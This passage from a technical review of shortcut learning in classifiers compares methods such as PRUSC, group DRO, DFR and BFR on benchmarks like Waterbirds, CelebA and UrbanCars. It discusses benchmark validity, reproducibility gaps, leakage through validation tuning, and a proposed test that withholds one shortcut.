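The evidence for PRUSC is better on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training images show a coloured patch on the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. Le and colleagues added patches to malignant test images, and ResNet-50 with standard training recognised only 34.4% of them as malignant. PRUSC raised this to 75.1% without any description of the patches, close to the 77.7% that DFR reached with artificial examples of malignant lesions with patches. On Waterbirds, PRUSC improved worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 82.5%.

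Each of those two tests measures only one cue. The number of clusters and the share of weights to keep are also the values that gave the best worst-group accuracy on CelebA, so the CelebA scores may be slightly too high.

### Whether benchmarks agree on the best method

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that methods that rank well on one benchmark often don't rank well on others, which suggests that they aren't generally better at removing shortcuts. The paper compared the published worst-group accuracies of 22 methods. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of objects photographed in varied contexts, were negatively correlated. DFR was best on Waterbirds and second worst on NICO++.

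They then proposed three requirements for a useful benchmark. Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others. Different methods should get different scores. And the benchmark should agree most with others where the spurious correlation causes a similar amount of difficulty. They measure that difficulty by

K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | standard model)]

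Both probabilities are for test examples in the worst group, and the reweighted model is trained with more weight on small groups. If the reweighted model typically gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 and the standard model gives it 0.2, K is log(0.6/0.2) = log 3, or about 1.1 per example. A K near zero means that correcting for the correlation barely helps.

The table shows some of the results for ResNet-50 on images and BERT on text. The two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks declines as the difference in K grows, so higher is better.

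| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet-9, original images | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MNLI, negation | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNet-9 failed all three requirements. This verdict applies to its original images, not to its versions with swapped backgrounds.

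The result for MNLI matters more here, because CHORD and ShortcutProbe both used its negation groups to test BERT. If K is near zero, a model may improve on these groups without relying less on negation. However, the case against MNLI is weaker than it looks in the table, because nearly all the benchmarks Bell and colleagues compared it with contain images, and they note that K depends on the model and that values for BERT and ResNet can't be compared.

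One recommendation for a new dataset is to calculate K and choose the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. Across eight datasets, this improved worst-group accuracy by only 0.35 points on average compared with always using group DRO, and it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on one of them. Calculating K also requires group labels, so this approach can't help with an unnamed shortcut.

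Four methods, all simple, did consistently well across the benchmarks: group DRO, reweighting, resampling and retraining the classifier on balanced data. None of the three requirements concerns several shortcuts at once, and the comparison did not include UrbanCars.

### Different results on the same benchmark

Scores can also differ when two research groups test the same method on the same benchmark. Li and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both trained ResNet-50 on UrbanCars. The first column below gives accuracy where both cues mislead, calculated from the published gaps, and the second gives worst-group accuracy. In Li and colleagues' experiments, group DRO and DFR had labels for both cues.

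| Method | Li and colleagues, both cues mislead | Deng and colleagues, worst group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 28.4 | 56.7 |
| LfF | 34.0 | 67.7 |
| DebiAN | 29.0 | 63.7 |
| JTT, reference after 1 epoch | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| DFR | 44.5 | 78.1 |
| Group DRO | 75.2 | 74.1 |

The score for standard training doubled. The true difference is at least this large, since worst-group accuracy can't exceed average accuracy on the images where both cues mislead. The difference also exceeds many of the gains papers report for new methods. Conclusions about particular methods changed too. JTT nearly doubled the accuracy of standard training in the first study but added nothing in the second, while DebiAN had no effect in the first and added seven points in the second.

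Deng and colleagues used their own implementations and caution that some differ materially from the published versions. On CelebA with ResNet-50, for example, their LfF reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.9%, compared with a published 77.2%. Their tables also contain unexplained values. Group DRO has the same in-distribution and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, which suggests a copying error. On CelebA, LfF with BFR averages 61.7% over three runs but scores 82.8% in a separate table for one run. The gains from BFR therefore need independent confirmation, including the rise from 56.7% to 82.7% when they added it to standard training on UrbanCars.

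Delzer and Bender designed their reproducibility study to be harder than the original tests. The training and validation sets are small, and in both, the cue matches the label in nearly all images. They compared group DRO and DFR with three methods based on explanations of a model's decisions. Two of these find the direction in feature space that represents the cue, then either remove it or penalise the model's sensitivity to it. The third, *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), makes small changes to images to reverse the model's decision and adds the changed images to the training data.

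Every method except CFKD needs group labels, so Delzer and Bender ran the others twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from an automatic tool that groups images by which regions influenced the model's decision. The tool had difficulty with complex features and very small groups.

The explanation-based methods generally did better than group DRO and DFR, and CFKD was the most consistent. Bender helped to develop CFKD, so this is not a fully independent test. The study also applied group DRO to an already trained model instead of from the start of training, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Each image in the study has one incidental feature with two possible values, so the ranking may not hold when there are several shortcuts.

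### Shortcuts that return with a new last layer

A corrected model may still contain the features that the shortcut depends on. Deng and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 on the hair-colour task in CelebA. They trained a model with each method, froze its features, and trained a new last layer on the original data, in which gender still predicts hair colour. In a second test, they continued standard training of the whole network for 30 epochs. The last column shows how accurately a separate linear classifier could predict gender from the frozen features.

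| Method | Worst group, original model | New last layer | After 30 more epochs | Gender from features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 43.9 | 40.0 | 40.9 | 93.2 |
| JTT | 81.1 | 36.5 | 42.8 | 93.4 |
| DFR | 80.6 | 42.2 | 43.7 | 91.9 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 40.7 | 42.6 | 92.5 |
| DFR with BFR | 81.9 | 44.4 | 63.5 | 67.5 |
| Group DRO with BFR | 88.0 | 64.1 | 44.4 | 72.2 |

With a new last layer, group DRO's worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.3% to 40.7%, almost the same as with standard training. A drop was expected for DFR, which never changes the features, but less so for group DRO and JTT, which train the whole network. Fine-tuning a corrected model on data with the old correlation may therefore bring the shortcut back.

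The original correction may still have been effective. As Deng and colleagues point out, a model can encode gender without using it to predict hair colour. A new last layer trained on balanced groups reached about 79% to 84% with every method's features, so the features also contained the information needed for the task.

BFR made the features more resistant, but not reliably. With group DRO, it helped when the last layer was replaced but hardly at all after continued training. With DFR, the pattern reversed, and the score of 63.5% had a standard deviation of 12.7 points.

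Changing the features can also affect other tasks. When Deng and colleagues trained a new last layer to recognise smiling, BFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% with group DRO's features but lowered it from 71.3% to 68.0% with JTT's. Adding BFR to group DRO also made lipstick 20.6 points harder to read from the features and heavy make-up 15.3 points harder, while narrow eyes, which are unrelated to gender, changed by only 0.2 points. Suppressing one cue thus also suppresses attributes that correlate with it, which could help if they are shortcuts too but hurt a later task that needs them.

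### How tuning leaks knowledge of the shortcut

When developers tune a method on labelled validation groups, they can see which version relies least on the labelled shortcut. The result therefore shows what the method can achieve when someone knows the shortcut, even if training used no shortcut labels.

The choice of model version can matter more than the method. In one run, Deng and colleagues combined JTT with a strong BFR penalty. The version with the best average validation accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, compared with 73.9% for the version with the best worst-group accuracy. Without group labels, a user would have had no reason to prefer the latter.

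A validation set can leak information even without group labels. The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 water birds on water and 56 on land, but the validation set has 133 of each, and its land birds are also evenly split. Anyone who tunes for ordinary validation accuracy is therefore selecting against reliance on the background.

Le and colleagues showed how large this effect might be, using a version of DFR that balances only the classes. When they retrained the last layer on training examples, worst-group accuracy was 75.5%. An earlier study had used the same method with validation examples and reported 92.6%, about as good as DFR with full group labels. The two studies also selected their examples differently, so the source of the data may not explain the whole gap.

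Using a validation set with the same correlation as the training data avoids the leak, but Delzer and Bender found that it makes tuning unreliable. Suppose the rarest group has five validation images, and two versions of a model have true accuracies of 60% and 80% on that group. The worse version has about a 36% chance of scoring at least as well as the better one on those five images. Part of a method's published advantage may therefore come from validation data that a user who doesn't know the shortcut wouldn't have.

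### A test with one shortcut withheld

A fair test of whether gains carry over to new shortcuts needs a dataset with at least three cues that testers can alter separately. The method is allowed to use information about two of them, but not about the third.

| Stage | Cues A and B | Cue C |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the method | Known | Chosen by someone else after the method is final |
| Training | Labels or augmentations allowed | No labels or augmentations; matches the class in most images |
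| Tuning | Labelled groups allowed | Matches the class as often as in training |
| Final test | Altered separately | Altered separately |

Existing tests most often miss the first row. For example, Kim and colleagues tested multi-objective training on a third and fourth cue that it had no labels for, but they chose those cues themselves. Cue C must also be independent of A and B within each class. Otherwise, a gain on C may just be the gain on A measured again, as with lipstick and gender.

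The main result should be the accuracy lost when C changes from matching to misleading, averaged over images where A and B match or mislead. A single gap could widen just because A no longer offsets C. Two comparisons help to interpret the result. Standard training shows how much reliance on C there was to remove, and the same method with C named shows how much it could have removed. If E is the average loss of accuracy, then

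carry-over = (E_standard − E_withheld) / (E_standard − E_named)

If changing C lowers the score by 40 points after standard training, by 34 when C is withheld and by 10 when C is named, the carry-over is (40 − 34)/(40 − 10), or 20%. A negative value would indicate amplification. The formula is useful only if naming C clearly helps, because otherwise the denominator is close to zero.

The final test set must be large and balanced, so that it has enough images in which all three cues mislead. If accuracy is near 70%, the difference between two models tested on separate sets of 500 images has a standard error of 2.9 points. With 2,000 images, it is 1.4 points. Testing both models on the same images usually reduces the standard error further, but repeated training runs are still necessary because results also vary between runs.

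Each cue should serve as C in turn, and the cues should differ in kind, for example a background, a small object and a texture. A method that hides image patches might work on the object but not on the texture. No method can work for every possible shortcut, so the separate results are more useful than their average because they indicate which kinds of shortcut fit the method's assumptions. Running the same test on a convolutional network and a vision transformer would show whether those results depend on the architecture.
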